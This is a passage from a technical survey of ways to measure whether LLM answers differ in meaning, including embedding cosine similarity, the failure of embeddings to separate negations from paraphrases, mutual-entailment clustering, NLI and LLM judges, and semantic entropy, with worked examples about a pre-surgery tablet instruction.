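D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

where eᵢ is the embedding of answer i and the sum runs over all pairs with i < j. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) uses this as its main measure of variety among ideas. If a model gives answer A twice and answer B once, the distances are 0, 0.38 and 0.38, and the mean is 0.25. If it gives A twice and C once, the mean is only 0.06. By this measure, the model that contradicts itself is about four times as consistent as the one that rephrases itself.

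The mean distance doesn't show how the answers are arranged. Ten answers made up of five identical pairs can have a large mean distance although half of them are redundant. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* therefore also reports the average distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour, which would be 0 for these pairs. As another check, it clusters the vectors and computes the entropy of the clusters.

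*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares two models by drawing 50 answers from each and averaging the cosine over all 2,500 cross-model pairs. This average is not a distance between the two distributions of answers. Suppose a model gives answers A and C equally often. Its mean distance from an exact copy of itself is 0.05, because the two answers contradict each other in half of the cross-model pairs. To correct for this, one can take the mean cross-model distance and, for each model, subtract half the mean distance between its own independent draws. For vectors of length 1, the result is half the squared distance between the two models' average embeddings. It is 0 for an exact copy, and also for any two models with different answers but the same average embedding.

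Cosine similarity also has no natural unit. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of the variety of claims that language models make, found that average similarity was 0.2 lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. According to the study, this difference shows only that diversity increased to some degree. Its preferred method is to split answers into claims and count the distinct ones, which gives a figure that readers can interpret.

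### The case for embeddings

The method's main advantages are that it needs only the finished text, so it works on models whose token probabilities are hidden, and that it takes little compute. Fifty answers need 50 runs of the encoder, after which the 1,225 pairwise cosines are simple arithmetic. Checking whether each answer in each pair implies the other could take 2,450 runs of a second model.

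Semantic entropy groups answers that entail each other in both directions and computes the entropy of the groups. In *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024) argued that this entailment test is too strict, because a small addition to one answer breaks the entailment in one direction. They proposed the mean pairwise cosine distance between embeddings instead, since it can treat two answers as nearly the same.

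A strict entailment test rejected three example pairs of answers. One pair described mitochondria as producing energy "for the cells" and as providing it "to cells in the body", and its embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.974. A pair on mammals, in which one answer added "like humans and dogs", scored 0.927. A pair on heating ice, which mentioned melting and boiling in different orders, scored 0.893. These cases show that an entailment test can treat answers as different when they agree. They don't show that embeddings can separate answers that disagree, because the answers in every pair agree. A method that gave all pairs of texts a cosine of 0.95 would look just as good on these examples.

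Grewal and colleagues also tested how well each measure predicted whether an answer was correct, using five answers per question from each of three small language models. The embedding measure had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all three sets of questions. On one set, with Llama 3.1 8B and the best cutoff for each method, the embedding measure accepted 78% of correct answers and 26% of incorrect ones, compared with 65% and 17% for semantic entropy. The difference between these two acceptance rates was 0.03 larger for the embedding measure with Llama, and up to 0.07 larger with the other models.

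This was useful evidence for short factual answers in 2024. But wrong answers to such questions tend to be different names or dates, which change both the wording and the meaning, so the test rarely shows which of the two a method detects. Grewal and colleagues also judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer, which they acknowledge may not suit longer responses.

### Testing wording and decision separately

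Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested the harder case directly. The study is an audit of software checks that embed two texts, compute their cosine and compare it with a fixed cutoff. Frias started from 20 reference sentences, ten for each of two tasks. One task was to tell whether two hypotheses were distinct, and the other was to tell whether a constraint survived a rewrite. Each reference sentence had four variants:

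| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | light paraphrase | full restatement |
| Opposite decision | small edit that reverses it | reversal in new words |

The result is 80 pairs, arranged like the four variants of the tablet answer. Frias matched the word overlap of the same-decision and opposite-decision variants within each column, without using any encoder. The audit covered nine configurations of seven encoders, including the exact configuration used in one deployed system.

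Frias tested whether the cosine tracks wording or decisions by computing two AUROCs for each configuration and task. The wording AUROC measures how well the cosine ranks close variants above distant ones among pairs with the same kind of decision. It was nearly perfect for all nine configurations, at 0.975 to 1.000. The decision AUROC measures how well the cosine ranks same-decision pairs above opposite-decision pairs at the same level of word overlap. It ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with medians of 0.740 and 0.728 on the two tasks. The deployed configuration scored 0.535 and 0.440, no better than guessing.

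The near-perfect result for wording is partly due to the design, because the close and distant variants differed in word overlap by about 0.64 on one task and 0.68 on the other. When Frias compared variants whose overlap differed by only 0.08 to 0.16, the cosine still responded to the difference, but the AUROC for wording fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

The results for decisions also show that some encoders represent reversals, so the claim that embeddings cannot represent negation is too strong. Frias compared total reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap with the reference sentence, about 0.72. The best two encoders, bge and mxbai, separated them with AUROCs of 0.900 and 0.895 on the first task and 0.790 and 0.820 on the second. The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of cutoff.

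These figures are imprecise because each cell of the design has only ten pairs per task. The 95% confidence interval for the best result, 0.900, runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons at matched overlap were clearly better than chance. The study has one author. A single language model generated the pairs, in the style of short software and clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled them. The overall pattern of strong sensitivity to wording and uneven sensitivity to decisions is more trustworthy than the ranking of individual encoders.

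### Why a simple test set makes embeddings look worse

People usually reverse an instruction by inserting or changing a word, and restate it by replacing most of its words. In Frias's corpora, natural reversals had an average word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for full restatements. In a test set that contains only these two kinds of pair, the pairs with similar wording are therefore the ones with opposite meanings.

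Frias simulated such a set by keeping only the close reversals and the distant restatements from the balanced corpus. The AUROC for decisions was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, meaning that every reversal scored as more similar than every restatement, and at most 0.040 in the other five. The encoders were the same as in the balanced test, but the simple test set made their sensitivity to wording look like a tendency to rate opposite meanings as more similar than equivalent ones.

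Frias also made this mistake. In an early result, restatements moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversals did in all 180 comparisons, but the restatements also shared far fewer words with the originals than the reversals did. When Frias held word overlap constant, reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons, so Frias had to drop the original claim.

The balanced set shows what an encoder can represent, while the simple set shows how a check will probably perform in practice, because its reversals and restatements resemble those that people naturally write.

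### Why no single threshold works

In the tablet example, the reversal has a higher cosine similarity to the reference than the paraphrase does, so any cutoff that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the reversal. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes the same point about caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. A cutoff can separate a valid match from an invalid one only if the valid match has the higher similarity, and in practice the scores of valid and invalid matches overlap.

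Even an encoder that separates decisions well at each level of word overlap needs a different cutoff at each level. In the Frias audit, the best cutoffs for close and distant wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. Using one cutoff for both lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on same-decision and opposite-decision pairs, by 0.05 to 0.15. Frias also tested five cutoffs from existing software and vendor advice, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95. Across 90 combinations of cutoff, configuration and task, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

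Cutoffs also don't carry over from one encoder to another. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between randomly chosen questions averaged about 0 with the encoder MiniLM and 0.69 to 0.76 with gte-base. At a cutoff of 0.55, about half of all questions have no match under MiniLM, while almost any two questions would match under gte-base.

### A deployed check and its attempted repairs

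The deployed system in the Frias audit used a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.60 to decide whether a rewritten instruction had drifted from the original. Frias tested it on 56 edits that changed the meaning, and it caught none of them. One edit replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" for trial participants with chest tightness. The two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608, so the system approved the edit.

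The cutoff was far too low to catch any of the 56 edits, which had cosines between 0.832 and 0.9997. The check also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, which scored between 0.869 and 0.993. Raising the cutoff would not have helped much, since balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.58 even when Frias chose the cutoff using the test data.

Two kinds of edit had lower AUROCs than negation. For negated instructions, the AUROC was 0.433 on the system's original test set and 0.442 on a set from a separate writing session. For edits that weakened an obligation, such as changing "must" to "should", it was 0.000 and 0.125. For changes to a quantity or unit, it was 0.160 and 0.067. Adding a test for the word "not" would therefore miss some of the most dangerous edits.

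Other components made similar errors at their default settings. An answer-grading tool accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. In 20% to 90% of cases, a filter for redundant documents discarded the document that disagreed. The developers' tests for four such components contained no pair with similar wording and opposite decisions, which may explain why nobody noticed the errors.

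Frias then evaluated three repairs. The first replaced the system's encoder with mxbai. The second combined the cosine with word overlap in a statistical model fitted to the 80 balanced pairs. The third used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. In the table, "in-sample" is the system's original test set and "held-out" is the separately written one. The NLI scores are AUROCs, and a score of 0.5 is chance in every row.

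| Repair | In-sample | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine combined with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| NLI model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Frias predicted that the second repair would pass, but it failed because the relation between wording and meaning differed between writing sessions. In the original set, faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50, mostly below those of the harmful edits, so the statistical model could use low overlap as a sign of faithfulness. In the held-out set, faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. A developer who tested the repair only on the original set would have released a check that performed little better than chance.

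The NLI result is a weak reason to doubt methods that group answers by mutual entailment, because they depend on the same kind of model. The held-out set has only 30 harmful edits and 10 faithful rewrites, and the confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so a moderately useful NLI model could have scored this low by chance.

### Negation in general-purpose encoders

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, studied negation with a larger collection of sentences and encoders built for general use. In one example, human raters scored the similarity between "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of the nine encoders in the example still placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth placed the two equally close. With bge-base, the cosine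 similarity was 0.96 for the negation and 0.88 for the paraphrase.

Cao repeated the comparison across a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. When raters had scored a pair between 0 and 0.2, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the second sentence in 99% of cases. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, they did so in about half of cases. The encoders thus treated a negation much like a sentence that is roughly equivalent but differs in some important detail. This is defensible as a measure of topical similarity, and the human rating scale also defines similarity largely by topic, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether two answers give the same advice.

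For the closest paraphrases, which raters had scored above 0.8, the general-purpose encoders' embedding of the paraphrase was nearer to the original than that of the negation was 77% of the time. This is far better than the AUROCs near 0 in Frias's simple test set, although Cao did not match word overlap either. Cao's result is probably better because its paraphrases keep more of the original words. The polar bear pair has an overlap of 0.5, whereas Frias's full restatements average 0.06. How badly an encoder seems to handle negation therefore depends heavily on how much the paraphrases differ in wording from the original.

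Other studies also find that encoders differ widely. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negated sentences with "fuzzed" ones, which serve as examples of surface change. The two distributions of similarity scores overlapped by 2% for one encoder and by 98% for another on a different dataset. Negation was also harder to detect in longer sentences. In a long sentence about grant funding from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026), changing "may" to "may very well" gave a cosine of 0.96, and changing it to "may not" gave 0.98. A single "not" is an even smaller part of a model answer, which often runs to several paragraphs.

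The weakness also appears in models that embed text and audio in the same space. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested two such models and found that a description negating a sound was at least as close to the description affirming it as to its own paraphrase. In one model, negating the sound changed the embedding only 12% as much as naming a different sound.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that the text encoder of an image model does represent negation. Adding "not" shifted the embedding by 31% of its length, and the shifts for different concepts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. The failure therefore lies in how the similarity score uses the embedding, as in the tablet example.

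Cao's proposed repair relies on the same idea. A small adapter multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by a weight and leaves the encoder unchanged. To set the weights, Cao uses the fact that the cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate. Given a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation, Cao takes each coordinate's term in the sentence's cosine with the paraphrase and subtracts its term in the cosine with the negation. Cao then averages these differences over a training set and scales them so that the largest equals 1. The weight for coordinate k is proportional to exp(a · vₖ), where vₖ is the coordinate's scaled average and a controls the strength of the adjustment.

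For the tablet answers, the scaled differences are 0 for subject, −4 for phrasing and 1 for the direction of the advice. With a = 1, the weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.018 : 2.72. The paraphrase's cosine rises from 0.62 to 1.00, and the reversal's falls from 0.90 to 0.37.

Real encoders improved much less. On the sentence pairs with human ratings, average accuracy at choosing the paraphrase over the negation rose from 77.3% to 81.9%, while the correlation with human ratings fell by about one percentage point. On a harder benchmark that mixes negation with antonyms and offers three choices, Cao found that the same weights raised accuracy only from 58.6% to 61.0%. When Cao instead learned the weights from 200 examples of the harder benchmark, average accuracy rose from 59.2% to 73.7%. As in Frias's audit, the correction worked best on texts like those used to fit it.

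Cao recommends applying the weights only to tasks that involve negation and keeping the original embeddings for the rest. This limits the side effects, but a developer has to know in advance which comparisons depend on negation, and with a large collection of model answers, that is often what the developer is trying to find out.

### The cost of sensitivity to composition

The more direct fix is to train the encoder itself on examples of reversed meaning. Ralev and colleagues tested this on four encoders. They trained one version of each on 100,000 examples from a set of search questions. For a second version, they made about 19% of the training examples near-misses, which are pairs of sentences with similar wording but different meanings. The near-misses added a negation, changed a spatial relation, changed the word order (as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog"), or changed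 which word a description applied to.

The second version was worse at search for every encoder. Ralev and colleagues scored each encoder by how high the relevant passages ranked in its top ten results, using benchmarks that neither version had seen in training. The score fell by 8–9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one, from 0.543 to 0.324. However, negations and spatial changes became noticeably less similar to their originals. The improvement was less clear for changes of order and description, and no cutoff would have separated them reliably.

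To explain the conflict, Ralev and colleagues adapt a proof by Kang and colleagues about encoders for images and text. A search encoder has to place a sentence close to other texts about the same things. They argue that this pushes the sentence's vector towards the sum of the vectors for its parts. A sum does not depend on order, so "dog bit man" and "man bit dog" give the same total. Ralev and colleagues conclude that any encoder of this kind will have some near-misses that no fixed margin can separate from paraphrases. They state the result for text informally, without a full proof. The result also doesn't show how common such cases are, so it is compatible with the AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90 that Frias found for the best encoders.

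The size of the trade-off may depend on the training setup. Each near-miss example trained the encoder to place a sentence close to an identical copy of itself and far from the altered version. An encoder can achieve this by pushing apart all texts that differ slightly, including paraphrases. Training typically lasted only about four minutes per configuration. A longer run that paired each near-miss with a real paraphrase might reduce search quality less.

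Ralev and colleagues recommend using embeddings only to find candidates and a second model to judge meaning. Their second model takes as input a table of cosines between every token in one text and every token in the other. MaxSim, a common way to summarize such a table, takes the best match for each token and averages the results. It improved search but gave near-misses very high scores, because each word in "the man bit the dog" has a close match in "the dog bit the man". A small transformer trained on the whole table gave near-misses much lower scores, since it could use the positions of the matches. However, its test pairs came from the same generated collection as its training pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would still work after a change of author, which made Frias's repairs fail.

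## Grouping answers by mutual entailment

Researchers can also compare two answers by what each one entails. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The tablet is small and red" entails "The tablet is red", but not the reverse. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as the same when each entails the other, and they sort sampled answers into clusters on this basis. The test gives a yes-or-no result, so nobody has to choose a similarity cutoff. But it needs a second model to judge entailment, and that model can make mistakes.

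### The argument for mutual entailment

If A and B entail each other, they are true in exactly the same possible situations, so neither adds information to the other. Conversely, if two texts mean the same, they are true in the same situations, so each entails the other. Mutual entailment also has the three properties needed to sort answers into meaning classes: every text entails itself, the order of the two texts doesn't matter, and if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

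Kuhn and colleagues require entailment to hold in the context of the question, so "Paris" alone can entail "Paris is the capital of France." The tablet answers similarly need interpretation, because an instruction is neither true nor false. "Take the tablet before surgery" has to be read as "The patient should take the tablet before surgery."

Kuhn and colleagues say that two answers have the same meaning if and only if they entail each other. In a later paper, Farquhar and colleagues, an overlapping group, write just "only if" and acknowledge that answers that entail each other don't always have the same meaning. There are also exceptions in the other direction, where answers with the same meaning don't entail each other.

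### Answers that agree without entailing each other

The table compares three answers with the reference "Take the tablet before surgery".

| Answer | Entails the reference? | Does the reference entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| More detail: "Take the tablet before surgery with a sip of water" | yes | no |
| A hedge: "You should probably take the tablet before surgery" | no | arguably |
| A true aside: "Take the tablet before surgery, which Dr Okafor will perform" | yes | no |

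The patient asked a yes-or-no question, and all three answers amount to yes, but a strict test still separates each of them from the reference. The aside is true, but entailment depends on what follows from the other text, and the reference doesn't mention Dr Okafor.

Whether these verdicts are errors depends on what the researcher wants to know. The sip of water matters if the question is "How should I take my tablet?" The hedge probably doesn't change what the patient does, but it matters to a researcher studying how firmly a model gives advice.

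One remedy is to compare only the part of each answer that addresses the question. Farquhar and colleagues come close to this by asking the model for short answers. They ask for a single brief sentence in their main experiments, and for as few words as possible, such as a name or a place, in an experiment on biographies. This removes most details and asides before the comparison. It is less useful for studying the long answers that a model normally gives, because the instruction changes the answers.

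### Answers that entail each other without agreeing

Suppose someone asks a model twice for a fact about the number seven, and it answers "It is prime" the first time and "It is odd" the second. Both statements are true in every possible situation, so neither can be true without the other. By the definition of entailment, each entails the other, even though they are different answers.

A similar problem arises with ordinary facts if the judge may use background knowledge. In reply to "Name a continent", the answers "Africa" and "Asia" become the claims that Africa is a continent and that Asia is one. Anyone who knows some geography already accepts both. If the judge could use every true fact, any two true answers would entail each other. But it needs some background knowledge to recognize that "H₂O" and "water" name the same substance.

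A usable test therefore needs some background knowledge but not too much, and the definition of entailment doesn't settle how much. In practice, the amount depends on the model that judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues use DeBERTa-large, a natural language inference model trained on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. It learned from those labels what a reader may reasonably infer from a sentence.

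### The clustering algorithm

The algorithm takes the sampled answers one at a time:

1. The first answer starts the first cluster.
2. For the next answer, the program joins the question to the new answer, and also joins it to the first member of an existing cluster.
3. It puts the two joined texts into the NLI model, which labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction.
4. It swaps the texts and runs the model again.
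5. If both labels are entailment, the new answer joins that cluster. Otherwise, the program tries the next cluster.
6. If no cluster matches, the answer starts a new one.

Suppose a model gives five answers to "Should I take my tablet before surgery?" The table shows the verdicts a careful reader would give.

| Answer | Compared with | Verdict | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Take the tablet before surgery" | – | – | A |
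| 2. "Yes, swallow it ahead of the operation" | 1 | entailment both ways | A |
| 3. "Do not take the tablet before surgery" | 1 | contradiction | B |
| 4. "Take the tablet prior to surgery" | 1 | entailment both ways | A |
| 5. "No, leave it until the operation is over" | 1 | contradiction | |
| | 3 | entailment one way only | C |

In answers 2 and 5, "it" refers to the tablet mentioned in the question. Unlike word overlap and many embeddings, the test correctly handles both answer 2, a paraphrase in very different words, and answer 3, a reversal of meaning in similar words.

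Answer 5 starts its own cluster because the entailment between it and answer 3 runs in only one direction. Leaving the tablet until after the operation implies not taking it before surgery. But answer 3 doesn't imply that the patient should take the tablet afterwards, since the surgeon may want the patient to stop taking it altogether. Both answers mean no, so the third cluster is a false difference.

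The example takes five comparisons, or ten runs of the NLI model, whereas comparing every pair would take 20 runs. The saving grows with the number of answers. For 50 answers that fall into two clusters, the algorithm needs at most 194 runs instead of 2,450. There are often few clusters in practice. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments with ten answers per question, the average number of clusters ranged from 1.27 to 3.89, depending on the set of questions and on whether the language model had answered correctly.

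This shortcut relies on transitivity: an answer that matches the first member of a cluster should also match the rest.

### An early check against human labels

Kuhn and colleagues tested the NLI verdicts by hand-labelling 300 generated samples each for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model has to answer from memory, and CoQA, a set of questions about passages that the model can read. The samples came from the 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open language model. The verdicts matched the human labels in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, though the paper's appendix gives the CoQA figure as 95.3%.

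This was an encouraging early result for short factual answers, but the two percentages lack a baseline. If nine of ten answers agree and one differs, 36 of the 45 pairs have the same meaning. A classifier that labelled every pair as the same would be right 80% of the time.

Even when accuracy on pairs is high, many sets of answers can also contain at least one error. If ten answers all mean the same, the algorithm has to get nine verdicts right to put them in one cluster. If errors are independent, it has a 51% chance of doing so with an accuracy of 92.7%, and a 66% chance with an accuracy of 95.5%. The true chances are probably higher, because some sampled answers are word-for-word copies and errors tend to occur together on difficult questions, but they are still lower than the accuracy on pairs.

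The accuracy also depends on how the model samples its answers. Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled another 100 verdicts at a temperature of 1.5, the accuracy fell to 61%. Many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and there is often no right verdict on whether one piece of nonsense entails another. NLI models can also fail on well-formed text, as one did on the separately written instructions in Frias's audit, and a verdict can flip when someone rewords one of the texts without changing its meaning.

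### Why the order of the answers can matter

Entailment is transitive, but a classifier's predictions of it may not be. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier sometimes accepts pairs that aren't quite equivalent. Small differences can then add up across a chain of accepted pairs, so that the first and last answers differ substantially in meaning.

Suppose the question is "When should I take my tablet?", and a model gives three answers:

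- X: "An hour before surgery"
- Y: "Shortly before surgery"
- Z: "Ten minutes before surgery"

A lenient classifier might label X and Y as the same, and Y and Z as the same, but label X and Z as different. The clusters then depend on which answer comes first.

| First answer | Clusters |
|---|---|
| X | {X, Y} and {Z} |
| Y | {X, Y, Z} |
| Z | {Y, Z} and {X} |

If Y comes first, X and Z both match it and join its cluster. If X comes first, Y joins its cluster, but Z does not match X and starts a new one. The entropy of the clusters is 0 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, although the model gave the same three answers in both.

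Kuhn and colleagues report that order effects caused no noticeable problem, because most of the matches they inspected were clear-cut. That is plausible for answers that name a person or a place. Advice is more likely to vary by degree, so order effects may be more common there.

If the classifier matches Y with both X and Z but doesn't match X with Z, no division into separate groups can fit all three verdicts. Requiring a new answer to match every member of a cluster keeps X and Z apart, but Y still joins whichever of them came first. Merging every chain of matches gives one cluster in any order, but it puts X and Z together despite the verdict that they differ. A researcher can measure how much the order affects the clusters by comparing every pair once, storing the verdicts and repeating the clustering with the answers in different orders.

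### How fine the classes should be

In the BSkyB example, the strict test separated "1 October 1998" from "in 1998" because the date entails the year but not vice versa. For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues calculated entropy over wordings, which did not flag the answer as unreliable.

Neither text shows whether the split is a mistake. The year is enough for a quiz, but a lawyer checking whether a contract had expired by a certain day needs the full date. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that clustering requires context and judgement. A researcher therefore must decide which differences matter before choosing a test.

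In the biography experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that counts two answers as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They adopted it because DeBERTa missed more true entailments than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The looser rule would merge the two BSkyB answers, and it would put answers 3 and 5 in one cluster. It would also merge the reference answer about the tablet with the detailed version, the version with an aside and probably the hedged one.

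Like compatibility, the looser rule is not transitive, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers even when every entailment verdict is correct. If a vague answer such as "in 1998" comes first, "1 October 1998" and "1 March 1998" can both join its cluster even though they disagree. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1 March 1998" starts a new cluster.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can replace the NLI model. For their sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and asked it whether the first semantically entails the second. It had to reply with entailment, contradiction or neutral. They chose GPT-3.5 because its labels agreed well with human raters and led to good detection of unreliable answers. For the biographies, DeBERTa gave better results on their training data than the larger GPT-3.5.

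A judge of this kind also lets developers control more easily how fine the classes are. They can write into the prompt that a year and a full date should count as the same, or that a hedge should count as different. An NLI model applies whatever standard it learned in training.

The disadvantages are that each comparison takes two runs of a large model and that a company can withdraw that model. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) used the same prompt with GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5. The results of the two studies therefore depend on different models' entailment judgments, even though the written procedure is the same.

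A model can also be asked directly whether two answers mean the same thing, without testing entailment. Farquhar and colleagues did this with GPT-4 when they marked answers against a reference, telling it to consider the question. A direct judgement takes one run instead of two, but it depends on the model's own criterion for sameness unless the prompt sets one.

### Classifiers trained on human judgements

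Developers can also train a classifier on people's judgements of whether two answers are the same. NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark that measures how varied a model's answers are, uses such a classifier. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, human annotators judged one pair of answers for each of 1,100 prompts, which came from real conversations with ChatGPT and had no single correct answer.

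Entailment works poorly for prompts that ask for a joke or a story, since neither makes a claim that could be true or false. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, two jokes about programming count as equivalent because both play on the double meaning of "bug", although neither joke entails the other.

The original NoveltyBench classifier could read at most 512 tokens, which is too few for a pair of long answers. Li and colleagues needed a higher limit for Darling, a training method that rewards a model for answers that are both good and varied. They trained a new classifier with a limit of 8,192 tokens on 1,000 of the annotated pairs. On another 100 pairs, the new classifier agreed with the annotators 78% of the time and the original one 79%. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so this test doesn't show which is more accurate.

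General-purpose models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini agreed with the annotators less often than either classifier did. The prompt may explain part of the gap. The models had to judge whether the second answer would give a reader substantially new information after the first, and that judgment can depend on which answer comes first. When one answer is a shorter version of the other, the second can add information only if it is the more detailed one.

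The trained classifier takes the two answers as input but not the prompt, so it can't account for what the user asked. It also takes the answers in a fixed order, and its design doesn't guarantee the same result if they are swapped. Mutual entailment avoids the order problem because the algorithm always checks both directions.

Li and colleagues built a separate classifier for mathematics and defined sameness differently for it. They wanted models to find varied ways to solve a problem, so they treated an algebraic and a geometric solution as different even when both reached the same result. Solutions that shared a general approach could also count as different if they diverged in crucial steps. An entailment test on the final answers would put all these solutions in one cluster.

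To train this classifier, Llama-3.3-70B, another language model, labelled pairs of solutions from eight models. The classifier matched these labels on 89% of 200 held-out examples, which measures its agreement with Llama rather than with people. The 78% for open-ended answers is lower but is better evidence about agreement with human judgement.

### How close the methods come to clusters sorted by hand

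McCabe and colleagues compared three clustering methods against a human annotator's grouping of the same answers. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions with several acceptable answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and kept 131 of the questions. GPT-4o-mini answered each one 100 times, and the annotator sorted the answers by meaning.

McCabe and colleagues compared entailment judged by GPT-4o-mini, entailment judged by a newer DeBERTa model that was not given the question, and clustering by embedding. For the clustering, they used DBSCAN, which links answers whose embeddings are closer than a chosen cosine distance and groups linked answers together. They measured each method's agreement with the annotator in three ways.

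Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that the method and the annotator classify the same way, as "same" or "different". In the tablet example, an annotator would group the answers as {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5}, while the algorithm puts 3 and 5 in separate groups. They disagree on one of the ten pairs, so pairwise agreement is 0.90.

The Fowlkes–Mallows index (FMI) considers only pairs that at least one of the two groupings puts together:

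FMI = √[(S/M) · (S/N)]

M is the number of pairs the method groups together, N is the number the annotator groups together, and S is the number both group together. In the tablet example, M is 3, N is 4 and S is 3, which gives an FMI of 0.87.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. A common version is

NMI = 2 · [H(U) + H(V) − H(U, V)] / [H(U) + H(V)]

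where H(U) and H(V) are the entropies of the two groupings and H(U, V) is the entropy of the groups formed by combining them. It equals 1 when the groupings are identical and 0 when one reveals nothing about the other. The tablet example gives 0.83.

The three scores respond differently when a method wrongly treats answers as having the same meaning. If a method put all five tablet answers in one cluster, pairwise agreement would drop to 0.40 and NMI to 0, but FMI would still be 0.63. A high FMI with a low NMI may therefore mean that a method is merging too many answers.

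The table gives McCabe and colleagues' results for questions on which the annotator found more than one meaning.

| Method | FMI | NMI | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Entailment, NLI model | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
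| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

The language model has the highest NMI, the NLI model the highest pairwise agreement, and the embeddings the highest FMI. With a radius of 0.05, the embeddings are within 0.02 of the language model on every score. These gaps are too small to rank the three approaches, particularly with one annotator and answers from one model. McCabe and colleagues chose the NLI model for the rest of their study because it performed about as well as the language model and cost less.

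The embeddings' good results depend on the radius. When it rises from 0.05 to 0.15, NMI falls from 0.71 to 0.27 while FMI falls only from 0.86 to 0.79, a pattern that excessive merging produces. A developer without human labels would have to guess the right radius. The entailment methods have no radius to set, though they depend on the choice of judge.

The questions are also easier for embeddings because different answers to "Name a continent on Earth" name different places, so the wording and the meaning change together. Negated advice is harder. McCabe and colleagues used a bge-base encoder, the type that placed Cao's sentence about polar bear DNA at a distance of 0.04 from its negation and 0.12 from its paraphrase. A radius of 0.05 would link that sentence to its negation but not to its paraphrase.

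## Semantic entropy and divergences over clusters

Researchers can measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning by sorting the answers into clusters and calculating the entropy of the clusters. Kuhn and colleagues introduced this measure, called semantic entropy. Researchers mostly use it to predict which answers are wrong. It describes the spread of one model's answers, so comparing two models requires another calculation on the same clusters.

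### The definition and the Paris example

Let P(c | x) be the probability that a model answers question x with any wording from meaning class c. Semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

where the sum runs over all meaning classes. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with two sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?"

| Answers and their probabilities | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
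|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

In the first set, every answer names a different city, so grouping by meaning doesn't change the entropy. In the second, "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one class with probability 0.9, and the formula gives 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325. The entropy over wordings is the same for both sets, although the first model is wrong half the time and the second 10% of the time.

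Ordinary entropy splits into a meaning part and a wording part, just as KL does:

entropy over wordings = semantic entropy + Σ P(c) · entropy of the wordings within c

In the second set, the two ways of naming Paris have probabilities in the ratio 5 to 4, which gives an entropy of 0.687. Multiplying that entropy by 0.9 gives 0.618, the difference between 0.943 and 0.325.

### Estimating it from a few answers

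In practice, a researcher has perhaps ten sampled answers and has to estimate the class probabilities from them. Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 formula takes the K clusters found in the sample and averages their negative log-probabilities:

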